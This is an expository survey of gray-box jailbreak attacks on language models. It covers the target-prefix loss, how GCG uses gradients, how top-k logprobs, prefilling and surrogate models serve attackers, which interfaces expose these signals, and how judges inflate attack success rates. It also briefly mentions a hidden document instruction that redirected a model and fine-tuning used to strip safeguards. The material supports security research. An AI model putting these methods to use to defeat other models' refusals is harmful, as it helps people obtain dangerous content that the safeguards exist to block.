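# Gray-box jailbreak attacks on language models, and how they compare with white-box attacks

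## Background on jailbreak attacks and how they are scored

Companies that release chat models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for malware or help making weapons. A jailbreak is an input that makes such a model comply anyway. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, usually by setting up a scenario that misled the model. In 2023 automated search also began to work reliably. In this kind of search, a program tries many versions of a prompt, scores each one, and keeps the ones that score better.

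The attacker's access determines what such a program can use as a score. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and can use them to compute gradients, which show how the score changes when each input number changes slightly. A gray-box attacker gets numerical or structural information beyond the model's text, usually token probabilities, but neither weights nor gradients. Authors disagree about exactly what the term "gray-box" covers. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read the text that comes back.

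### From prompt to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities for the next token:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u/T}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the sum runs over every token $u$ in the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across the vocabulary. The software around the model then either picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling).

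Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the words "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. If "all" is drawn, the software adds it to the sequence and the model computes new probabilities for the next word. This process repeats until the answer ends. Each new token therefore depends on both the prompt and what the model has already written, so the first few words of an answer can steer the rest.

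Interfaces that reveal these probabilities usually give them as natural logarithms, called logprobs. A logprob of 0 means a probability of 100%, and anything less likely has a negative logprob. In an example from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a model classifying a news headline gives "Art" a logprob of −0.028, or about 97%, and "Sports" a logprob of −4.28, or about 1.4%. Logprobs are convenient because the logprob of a whole sequence is the sum of its tokens' logprobs. The interface in that guide returned logprobs for at most five candidate tokens per position, out of a vocabulary of many thousands.

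### What refusal training does

Pretraining, the first stage, teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and nothing in that task singles out harmful requests. Developers then continue training on instructions paired with suitable responses. To get refusals, they mix in harmful requests paired with a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that this stage drives down:

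$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p_\theta\big(y^{(j)} \mid x^{(j)}\big)$$

In this formula, $N$ is the number of training examples, $x^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th prompt and $y^{(j)}$ is the desired response to it. The weights are $\theta$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns under those weights. Each term of the sum is the logprob of a desired response, added up over its tokens, and training adjusts the weights to make these logprobs high. According to earlier results that the same paper cites, a training set with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

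Many developers add a stage of preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. Safety training makes unwanted answers unlikely but doesn't remove the model's ability to write them. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed that standard safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a response. If the response starts by complying, the training may do little to prevent the rest of the unwanted answer.

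Newer methods do better on this point. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training. Summed over the response, it suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard preference training, and the gain persisted well past the opening. However, in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training refusals on three models and caution against treating any of these methods as a complete defense. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in a survey that current models refuse plain harmful requests more often than their predecessors did, but automated attacks still get past them.

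### The attacker's goal and the usual stand-in for it

Suppose that a judge, human or automatic, reads a request and an answer and decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. The attacker wants the prompt that makes an accepted answer as likely as possible. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write this goal down directly. With $a$ for the attack prompt and $\mathcal{Y}_x$ for the set of all answers to request $x$ that the judge would accept, it is

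$$\min_{a}\; -\log \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_x} p(y \mid a)$$

Nobody can compute this in practice, because the set of acceptable answers is astronomically large. Optimizers need something cheaper, and most of them use a target prefix: a few compliant opening words, typically "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, made this the standard choice. The loss, which the attack tries to push down, is the negative log-likelihood of the prefix:

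$$\mathcal{L}(a) = -\log p(y^\star_{1:H} \mid a) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y^\star_i \mid a,\, y^\star_{1:i-1})$$

- $a$ is the full sequence of tokens that the model receives. In the usual setting it contains the request, which stays fixed, and an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens after the request that the attacker is free to change.
- $y^\star_{1:H}$ is the target prefix, $H$ is its length in tokens, and $y^\star_i$ is its $i$-th token.
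- $y^\star_{1:i-1}$ stands for the target tokens before the $i$-th (none, when $i$ is 1).
- $p$ is the probability that the target model, the model under attack, assigns.

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.001, 0.8 and 0.9 to the three tokens of a prefix, the loss is about 7.2, and nearly all of it comes from the first token. A suffix that raises the first probability to 0.5 lowers the loss to about 1.0. Refusal training lowers the same kind of loss, but the developer adjusts the weights to make a refusal likely, while the attacker adjusts only the input to make a compliant opening likely.

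Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening of a harmful answer because a complete answer would tie the search to one request and one wording, when the model might produce other wordings more readily. An opening leaves the rest of the answer free, and they found that a model that has begun with an affirmation tends to continue in the same vein. The target also repeats the request, because aiming at the first token alone is too loose for text attacks. A suffix telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" likely.

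### Where the stand-in goes wrong

The loss depends only on how likely the model is to begin its response with the target prefix. Suppose a model has been trained never to reveal the ending of a detective novel, and the target prefix is "Sure, here is how the novel ends:". Prompt A produces this prefix with probability 0.9, but 19 times out of 20 the model then writes that it cannot spoil the book. Prompt B produces the prefix with probability 0.02. Under prompt B the model is more likely to open with "It was the gardener", and with probability 0.6 it opens this way and reveals the whole ending. Prompt A therefore has the lower loss, although prompt B reveals the ending more often.

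The loss is about 0.1 for A and 3.9 for B, so an optimizer keeps A. A judge who read the answers would accept roughly 5 in 100 from A (assuming that its other openings all lead to refusals) and at least 60 in 100 from B. The loss therefore rewards openings that are not followed by compliance, and it does not count compliance that starts with other words.

Real models can begin their answer affirmatively and then refuse. *PrisonBreak* (2024), a study of attacks that flip bits in a model's weights, calls this backtracking. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports that generic prefixes often lead the model to repeat the prefix and then refuse.

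In the most thorough measurement of this problem, Zhu and colleagues ran 800 attacks with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the standard white-box optimizer for suffixes, against four models from 2023 and 2024, and labeled every answer by hand. Roughly 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Llama-2 mostly refused outright, whereas Gemma-2 rarely refused and tended to begin with the target prefix, then give an answer that was incomplete, off topic or sarcastic. Suffixes with lower loss led to fewer outright refusals, but more than 80% of them still failed. Zhu and colleagues then wrote the prefix into the model's answer, which sets the loss to zero, and let the model continue. This eliminated outright refusals but barely changed the success rate.

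The loss is still somewhat informative. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) plots it for suffixes used against Vicuna-13B, a 2023 model. Suffixes with a high loss mostly fail, but those with a low loss include both successes and failures, so a low loss seems closer to a precondition for success than proof of it. The choice of prefix also matters a great deal. Llama-3 seldom starts an answer with "Sure" but often starts with "Here", and when Zhu and colleagues picked prefixes to suit each model, GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 16% to 70%. The original loss remains in use despite its faults, for example in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026).

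### Test sets, judges and attack success rate

To score an attack, researchers run it on a fixed list of requests, and two lists are used most. One is AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published together with the GCG attack. It has 500 harmful strings, which the attack must make the model output word for word, and 500 harmful behaviors phrased as instructions, where any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success. Later work mostly uses the behaviors, often a subset of 50 without near-duplicates.

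Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built a larger set, *HarmBench*, because they found earlier evaluations impossible to compare. It contains 510 behaviors, of which 400 are text only and 110 involve images. The text-only behaviors are 200 standard requests much like AdvBench's, 100 requests for copyrighted material, and 100 requests that come with a passage of context. The contextual requests are meant to make the test more realistic. One of the researchers spent ten minutes per request on Google and found answers to 10 of 20 sampled AdvBench requests, but to none of 20 contextual ones.

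The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests for which the attack obtains an answer that counts. With several attempts allowed per request it is

$$\text{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\exists\, t \le K : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\,\big]$$

where $n$ is the number of requests, $q_i$ is the $i$-th request, $y_{it}$ is the model's answer to it on attempt $t$, and $K$ is the number of attempts. $J$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. The bracket with the bold 1 counts a request once if any attempt succeeds, however many others fail.

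The crudest judge counts an answer as a successful jailbreak if it contains no stock refusal phrases. Other judges are classifiers fine-tuned for the task, such as HarmBench's version of Llama 2 13B, or general chat models with grading instructions. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress that any such judge is an imperfect substitute for the success criterion people care about. The criteria also differ. HarmBench counts a clear attempt at the behavior as a success even if, for example, the code is wrong, whereas Zhu and colleagues require a complete, on-topic and realistic answer.

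A lenient judge counts some harmless answers as successful attacks, which inflates the attack success rate (ASR). The inflation is worst for attacks that produce many evasive or garbled answers, so it can change which attack looks best.

The scoring method can greatly change an attack's measured success rate (ASR). In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu or Hmong, using 50 AdvBench requests and three small open models. The attack had the highest ASR of eight attacks, 96.0%, when scored by phrase matching, and the lowest, 2.7%, when a chat model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. Nguyen and colleagues read one model's 50 final answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

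Fine-tuned judges are better but still make mistakes. In the AdvPrefix experiments, existing judges gave an ASR as high as nearly 40% on Gemma-2, while hand labels gave 10%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared HarmBench's classifier with human votes on 596 answers. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Gao suggests multiplying a reported ASR by 83.5%, so that 60% would become about 50%. This correction doesn't work for every judge. Three general chat models in the same test missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful answers, which makes an ASR too low.

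Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report worse results in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where judges were on average only slightly better than chance on answers to attacks. The sample included only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy on all answers. It is still relevant to reported ASR, which counts flagged answers.

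The number of attempts also affects the ASR, even with a perfect judge. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 1%, the probability of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the 50 requests in their original wording, with no attack, and sampled 100 answers to each. At least one answer counted as a jailbreak for half of the requests under the stricter judge, and for all of them under phrase matching. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens the model generates before a phrase-matching judge is applied can shift an ASR by up to 30%, and HarmBench fixes this number at 512.

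## What gray-box access means

Gray-box access gives an attacker some information beyond the model's text output, but not the weights. It falls between full access to the weights, which lets an attacker compute the target-prefix loss, and access through a chat website. An attacker using the website sees only an answer, often the same refusal every time, and has to guess whether the last change to the prompt lowered the loss.

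What this information consists of varies from product to product. Much of it comes through an API (application programming interface), the channel through which customers' programs send prompts to a model and receive answers. Some APIs return token probabilities along with the answer. Others let the customer write the answer's first words, or train a private version of the model. The main capabilities are these, and an attacker can have several at once:

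| Capability | What the attacker learns | Who has it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The wording of each answer, and rough probabilities if the attacker samples many answers | Anyone who can use the model |
| Top-k logprobs | The logprobs of the k likeliest tokens at each position in the answer | API customers, for some models only |
| Full logits | The score of every token in the vocabulary, however unlikely | Anyone who runs an open-weight model |
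| A loss value from training | One number for how unlikely the model finds a chosen answer to a chosen prompt | Customers of fine-tuning services that report the loss |
| Control of the answer's opening words | How the model continues from an opening it would not have picked | Anyone who runs an open-weight model, and API customers of models that accept such openings |
| Knowledge of the tokenizer or base model | How the target splits text into tokens, or which public model resembles it | Anyone, if the developer discloses it or the attacker works it out |
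| Weights | All of the above, plus gradients and internal activations | The developer, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model |

### How much the numbers reveal

An attacker who sees all the logits can compute every logprob with the softmax function. From a complete list of logprobs, the attacker can also recover the logits, except for an unknown constant added to all of them. That constant doesn't affect how prompts are scored, because the loss uses only logprobs.

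An attacker learns less when the API returns only the most likely tokens. Suppose it returns the 20 most likely first tokens, the last of which has a probability of 0.0001, and "Sure" isn't among them. The attacker then knows only that the probability of "Sure" is at most 0.0001. If two suffixes both leave "Sure" off the list, the attacker can't tell which is better, even if one makes "Sure" a hundred times more likely than the other does.

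Even a short list of logprobs can help an attacker considerably. *JULI* (2025), an attack that uses a model's own logprobs, compared several list lengths on Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model. On the paper's measure of harmful information, the model's answers scored 0.39 without the attack and 3.44 when the attack had white-box access. With only five logprobs, the attack raised the score to 2.21, about 60% of the increase it achieved with white-box access. With logprobs for the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the score was 3.05.

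A second limitation is that an ordinary API returns logprobs only for the tokens the model actually wrote, while each term of the loss after the first token assumes that the answer so far matches the target prefix. If the model opens with "I'm sorry", the second list of logprobs shows what could follow "I'm", but the attacker needs to know what could follow "Sure". To get the rest of the loss, the attacker has to start the answer with the target's opening words (prefilling) or find an API that also returns logprobs for text the customer supplies. OpenAI withdrew the second option around September 2023, according to *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024). The researchers then had to reconstruct the loss token by token, at a higher cost.

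*Steering Away from Refusal* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents Distribution Jailbreak, an attack that uses only the probabilities for the first token of the answer. For open models, the attack reads the full distribution from the logits. For closed models that return logprobs, it takes the top 20 and treats the rest as negligible. Where an API returns no probabilities, it estimates them by sampling the first token many times at temperature 1 and counting how often each token appears.

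That last method needs only text, so the difference between black-box and gray-box access is partly the number of queries required. Counting works well for common tokens but poorly for rare ones. A token with a probability of 0.001 has only about a 10% chance of appearing at all in 100 samples, whereas a single query that returns its logprob gives the exact figure. The token that opens a compliant response is usually rare early in an attack, so an attacker without logprobs is at the greatest disadvantage then.

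### One kind of access, three labels

Authors agree that an attacker with the weights is white-box and that an attacker who sees only text is black-box. They disagree about how to classify an attacker who sees logprobs or logits.

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) applies the term "gray-box" to its attack, RAILS, which assumes that the attacker can query the target and see its output logits but not its weights or gradients. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same label for an attack that reads token logprobs, and *May I have your Attention?* (2025) defines "grey-box" similarly. The term also appears outside jailbreaking. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024), a study of how to detect and extract a model's training data, defines a gray-box attacker as one with standard API access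 to the top-k logprobs.

Others count the same access as white-box. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, recognizes only two kinds of attacker, black-box attackers who observe only text and white-box attackers with access to internal states "such as logits or gradients". Mia and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey. So do Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, although they concede that an attacker who sees logits may lack the rest of the white-box information. Their survey has only two top-level categories for attacks, so attacks that use logits had to go into one of them.

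Hayase and colleagues call their attack, Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ), black-box because the attacker has no direct access to the target's weights, even though the attack reads the target's logprobs. They take this usage from earlier research on image classifiers, which called attacks black-box when they queried a model and optimized against its outputs. Fu and colleagues likewise treat logprobs as part of a model's output. *JULI* applies the term most broadly, using it even for an attacker who sees a logprob for every token in the vocabulary.

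The same attack can therefore be labeled gray-box, black-box and white-box. *May I have your Attention?* lists GCQ as gray-box, Hayase and colleagues call it black-box, and Yi and colleagues discuss it among gradient-based white-box attacks, although it takes no gradient from the target. *May I have your Attention?* also lists BEAST as gray-box, but Mia and colleagues classify it as white-box in their survey, even though they describe it as gradient-free.

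Fu and colleagues report a success rate above 94% on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, for what they call a black-box method. For OpenAI's models, the method uses the top-20 logprobs, which a chat window doesn't show, so a reader who takes "black-box" to mean text only would wrongly conclude that anyone with a chat window could do the same. The label "white-box" can instead make readers overestimate the access an attack needs. A company that keeps its weights secret may assume that no white-box attack applies to it, and then return logprobs to every customer.

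"Gray-box" is the clearest of the three names because it distinguishes access to logprobs from access to weights or to plain text alone, but it still covers attackers who may have little else in common. *SoK* (2025), a security analysis of GPT and DeepSeek models, describes logit-based attacks as needing "partial internal access", and its examples include attacks that push the model toward low-ranked tokens. Those attacks require changing how the software picks tokens as well as seeing the probabilities, and an API that returns logprobs doesn't necessarily allow such changes. A precise description of an attack therefore states what the attacker can observe and what the attacker can change.

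### Cases that test the definition

AutoDAN is a good test of the definition because it is usually labeled white-box, yet no step uses the target's gradient. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) searches for jailbreak prompts that read like normal prose, using a genetic algorithm, a method that breeds better candidates from a population of existing ones. The search starts from a jailbreak prompt that a person wrote, which a language model rewrites into many variants. Each variant's score is the log-likelihood that the target begins its answer with a compliant opening. The best variants survive unchanged. The algorithm makes new ones by exchanging sentences between prompts, swapping in words that have appeared in high-scoring prompts, and having a language model rephrase the result. The target provides a score for each prompt and its answers, which the program checks for refusal phrases.

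Park and colleagues, Fu and colleagues, and Mia and colleagues all list AutoDAN as white-box. This is consistent for Mia and colleagues, who count logits as white-box information, but harder to reconcile with how the other two papers label other attacks. Park and colleagues call a different attack gray-box because it uses logprobs and needs no gradients, which is also true of AutoDAN. Fu and colleagues call their own logprob attack black-box. Hayase and colleagues point out that AutoDAN's loss is the same as GCQ's, and they call GCQ black-box too.

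There is a practical argument for the white-box label. AutoDAN needs the log-likelihood of an entire opening phrase for every candidate, and most APIs don't return that, so in practice researchers run the target on their own machines. But this describes where people run the attack. What the attack needs is a score, which makes it gray-box. (A separate attack, also named AutoDAN, does use gradients. Yi and colleagues describe it, and it is white-box by anyone's definition.)

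The same gap between what an attack needs and what the attacker has comes up when researchers attack an open-weight model only through its logits. Nurlanov and colleagues do this with Llama 2 and other open models. They define their threat model as gray-box but later call Llama 2 the "white-box source model". Both descriptions make sense, because the algorithm needs only the logits but the researchers had the whole model.

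RAILS does not necessarily threaten every closed model whose API returns some logprobs. Researchers running a model on their own machines can read the logits at every position of the target prefix, and their queries use only computing time. In their candidate-selection experiments, Nurlanov and colleagues ran 600 rounds of 1,024 candidates, or about 614,000 prompts in total. Few API customers could send that many harmful requests without the provider noticing, and a list of only the top 20 logprobs would omit many of the scores. Such experiments show that gradients are unnecessary, but researchers can determine whether an attack is feasible through a particular API only by running it there, as Hayase and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

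An attacker may know or suspect which open model a company built its product on. If the company runs that model unchanged, the attacker can download the same weights and has white-box access, however little the product's API returns. If the company has trained the model further, the attacker has only the weights of a closely related model. This access is gray-box because it gives the attacker structural information about the target but not the target's own weights. The attacker can use the related model as a surrogate, a local model that supplies gradients or easily obtained scores in place of the target.

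An attacker who is unsure of the base model can spread the bet. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), which deals with machine-learning models in general, uses "gray-box" for exactly this kind of uncertainty. The attacker gives each candidate model $M_i$ a probability $\pi_i$ of being the target and optimizes against the average of their predictions:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_i \pi_i \, p(y \mid x, M_i)$$

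Here $x$ is the input and $y$ the output. After each output from the real target, the attacker can update the probabilities with Bayes' rule. If two candidates start at 50% each, and the target gives a reply with probability 0.02 under the first and 0.005 under the second, the first candidate rises to 80%. This attacker may have full gradients for every candidate and still not know which gradients apply to the target.

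A deployed model's behavior depends not only on its weights but also on its system prompt, the instructions it receives from the company that runs it. To test how much the system prompt matters, Park and colleagues prepared attack prompts against seven open models under default conditions, then sent the same prompts after changing only the system prompt to give the model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted. On Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, the success rate of the logprob attack rose from 2% to as much as 58%. On Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, AutoDAN's success rate fell from 54% to as little as 2%. An attacker who has a product's weights but not its system prompt may therefore misjudge how well an attack will work against the product.

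"Gray-box" also has a wider meaning, which goes back at least to *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* by Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023). They objected that research on attacks usually assumed either full access to the weights or an API that only generates text, when real APIs already offered more. They tested three new features of the GPT-4 API. They used the first, fine-tuning, to remove safeguards. The second let the model call outside functions. The model readily disclosed the list of functions available to it and could be made to call them with arbitrary inputs. The third let the model look things up in uploaded documents. When a document contained a hidden instruction, the model followed it instead of summarizing the document.

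Two of these three features have little to do with searching for a jailbreak prompt. A list of functions gives an attacker information beyond the model's normal answer, but the attacker can't use it to judge whether one suffix is better than another. Fine-tuning lets a customer change the model's behavior and, if the service reports the training loss, see a number that depends on the probability of a chosen answer. Only that number is useful for a search over prompts. The wider meaning of "gray-box" is still a helpful reminder that a provider can make new attacks possible without revealing any probabilities.

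### What interfaces expose in late 2026

OpenAI still documents logprobs in *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main API. Customers can request a logprob for each token of the answer, along with a list of likely alternatives. The list can have up to 20 entries, according to *openai responses options*, code from a third-party software kit that cites OpenAI's reference. The limit in OpenAI's 2023 guide was five. A user in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirmed that a request for 20 works on GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from April 2025.

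Most of the newest models are reasoning models, which write out their working, usually hidden from the user, before they answer. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, lists logprobs among the features that reasoning models don't support. The list also includes logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the logits of chosen tokens. Attackers have used it to recover logprobs for tokens outside the top few that an API returns. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a forum thread from March 2026, a user quotes an error message from OpenAI's API to the same effect.

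There has been at least one exception to the general rule that reasoning models don't return logprobs. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 let customers switch reasoning off, and a developer reported in January 2026, in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, that both models then returned logprobs unless the request also required a fixed output format. Later models may not allow this. OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra*, about a 2026 flagship model, lists five levels of reasoning from "low" to "max" and no way to turn it off. EvoLink, which resells access to the model, states that the model rejects requests for logprobs. A reseller's page is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own, but it is consistent with the general rule.

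Logprobs would also be less informative for a reasoning model, because the probability of the answer's first word depends on hidden reasoning that can differ each time the model runs. An attacker would have to average over many runs to tell whether a change to the prompt had helped.

For Anthropic's Claude models, the gray-box capability that has mattered most is prefilling, in which the customer ends the request with the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Anthropic's older guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends it for ordinary purposes such as getting an answer in a fixed format or keeping a character consistent in role-play. Newer Claude models do not accept prefilled requests. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Fable 5.1 states that prefilling returns an error, as it already did with Fable 5. The *Claude Platform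 release notes* (2026) warn customers that the same can happen when they move from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October.

OpenAI's API also accepts messages written as the model, but its documentation describes them as earlier turns in the conversation. An attacker can use them to invent a history in which the model has already complied. This is weaker than prefilling, where the model has to continue from the middle of a sentence the attacker wrote for it.

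Even with these routes closed, an API can still return more than plain text. According to Anthropic's release notes, refusals can carry a category, such as "bio", and some arrive before the answer starts while others cut it off partway through. An attacker can therefore learn which kind of rule a request triggered, and roughly when. This goes beyond the model's text, so it counts as gray-box access, but the information is very coarse. Two prompts blocked at the start for the same reason get the same label, even if one came much closer to getting through.

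## What gradients contribute to a white-box attack

Gradients give an attacker much finer guidance than a refusal label does. GCG uses them to choose which changes to the suffix to test, then measures the loss for each change before accepting it. An attacker who can see only the loss can still test changes this way, but must choose them without gradients. How much this weakens the attack depends on how well gradients predict which changes will lower the loss.

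### One iteration of GCG

Suppose the suffix has 20 tokens and the model's vocabulary has 32,000, as Llama 2's does. There are then about 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 ways to change a single token. Ideally, Zou and colleagues would measure the loss of every one and keep the best, but that would take 640,000 runs of the model for one small change. GCG takes a shortcut:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position. This gives 640,000 numbers, one for each possible swap.
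2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative numbers. Over 20 positions this makes 5,120 swaps.
3. Draw 512 candidates, each time picking a position at random and then a token at random from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on each candidate (a forward pass) and compute its exact loss.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again from there.

Zou and colleagues used these settings in their experiments, with 500 iterations per attack. A full run therefore computes 500 gradients and measures 256,000 candidates. An attacker who tried to measure every swap would need more than twice that many measurements for the first iteration alone.

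The first step works even though tokens are discrete and gradients describe small changes, because a model begins by turning each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers. We can write the choice of token at one position as a list of 32,000 entries, all 0 except for a single 1 (a one-hot vector). Multiplying this list by the model's table of embeddings gives that token's embedding. The loss has a derivative with respect to each entry, even though no text corresponds to an entry of 0.1. One backward pass, which works back from the loss to the input, computes all 640,000 derivatives.

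Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, write the derivative for token $v$ at position $i$ as

$$g_{i,v} = \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}\mathcal{L}^{\top}\,\mathbf{e}_v$$

where $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the embedding of the token now at position $i$, $\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding, and $\mathbf{e}_v$ is the embedding of the candidate. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as if it changed at a constant rate, then estimates the loss after the swap:

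$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} \approx \mathcal{L} + \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}\mathcal{L}^{\top}(\mathbf{e}_v - \mathbf{e}_i) = \mathcal{L} + g_{i,v} - g_{i,c}$$

Here $c$ is the current token. At any one position, $\mathcal{L}$ and $g_{i,c}$ are the same for every candidate, so the tokens with the lowest $g_{i,v}$ have the lowest estimated loss.

### Why the gradient is only a rough guide

The estimate is accurate for small changes to an embedding, but a swap replaces the whole embedding at once. Suppose an embedding were a single number $x$ and the loss were $(x-1)^2$. The current token is at 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. For a token at 1, the estimate predicts that the loss will fall by 2, but it falls by only 1. For a token at 3, the estimate predicts a fall of 6, so a ranking by gradient would put this token first, but the loss actually rises from 1 to 4.

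Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which adds another problem. Xu and colleagues point out that GCG's score mixes the direction of a jump with its length. A distant token in roughly the right direction can outrank a nearby one in exactly the right direction, even though the estimate is less reliable over longer distances. Their attack first shortlists the tokens whose direction best matches the steepest descent, then favors those with a larger estimated decrease in loss.

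*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey of earlier attacks on text models, notes that such estimates assume the loss is close to linear around the current input and the rest of the input stays fixed. GCG satisfies the second assumption within an iteration because it changes one token at a time. An attack that combines several promising swaps can't rely on that assumption, because two swaps that each lower the loss on their own may raise it when combined.

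The gradient describes the loss only near the current prompt, so the result of a search can depend on where it starts. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) ran GCG on Gemma 2 2B, a small 2024 model, and found that the starting prompt strongly affected whether the search succeeded. Prompts optimized in parallel often ended with very different losses. However, they were searching for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside the model, a task they describe as highly prone to dead ends, so the starting point may matter less for jailbreaks.

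Some evidence also suggests that GCG ignores useful information in the gradient. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) examined 1,000 iterations of GCG and found that the winning swap usually replaced a token whose own derivative was positive. A possible reason is that, in the Taylor estimate, a high $g_{i,c}$ lowers the estimated loss of every replacement at that position. GCG picks positions at random and never uses this value. The paper's attack, MAGIC, replaces only tokens with positive derivatives.

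### A filter followed by a selection step

Hayase and colleagues describe each iteration of GCG as two stages. A filter uses the gradient to cut a large set of swaps down to a shortlist, and a selection step picks the best candidate using only loss values, so only the filter needs the weights. They call the gradient "a rather weak signal" and say this is why GCG combines it with a greedy search.

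A weak filter can still save a lot of work. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of all swaps would lower the loss substantially, but 1 in 100 of the shortlisted swaps would. A sample of 512 from the shortlist contains at least one good swap 99% of the time, compared with 40% for a sample of 512 from all swaps. Without the filter, an attacker would need about ten times as many measurements to get the same odds.

Zou and colleagues' comparisons with older methods show that an attack's success depends heavily on how it selects token substitutions. AutoPrompt, a 2020 method, uses the gradient to make the same kind of shortlist as GCG. In their tests it also measured 512 candidates per iteration, but it chose a single position to change before measuring any of them. When the goal was to make the model output an exact harmful string, AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% of strings with Vicuna-7B and 3% with Llama-2-7B-Chat,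 while GCG succeeded on 88% and 57%. PEZ and GBDA, which use gradients to adjust a continuous stand-in for the tokens, produced none of the strings on either model.

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, tested GCG with less accurate gradients. They trained a linear formula to predict the gradient from the model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers that a forward pass produces anyway. GCG did about as well with predicted gradients as with exact ones. On HarmBench requests, its success rate against Qwen2.5-3B, a 2024 model, was 50.9% with predicted gradients and 49.4% with exact ones. Against Qwen3-4B, from 2025, the rates were 4.4% and 5.0%.

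The same substitution did far more damage to an attack that takes ten small gradient steps in embedding space without measuring alternatives. On Qwen2.5-3B, this attack succeeded 72.1% of the time with exact gradients and 18.7% with predicted ones. GCG tolerates errors in the gradient because a bad suggestion wastes only one measurement. Ciosek and colleagues showed that a rough gradient is enough for GCG, but they did not test whether it needs a gradient at all by running it with randomly proposed swaps. Their predictor also requires the model's weights, both for training and for reading the hidden states.

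Predicting the gradient let GCG process 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second. The speedup is smaller when the attack measures more candidates per iteration. *Claudini* (2026), a study of automatically designed attacks, counts computation using the standard approximation that a backward pass takes twice the arithmetic of a forward pass. A gradient needs one of each, so it takes as much arithmetic as three forward passes. When an iteration also measures 512 candidates, the gradient accounts for less than 1% of the arithmetic, so predicting it saves little.

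The two-stage view also suggests that an attacker without the weights could replace the filter with random proposals or another model's gradients, provided the attacker can still obtain the target's loss.

### What else the weights provide

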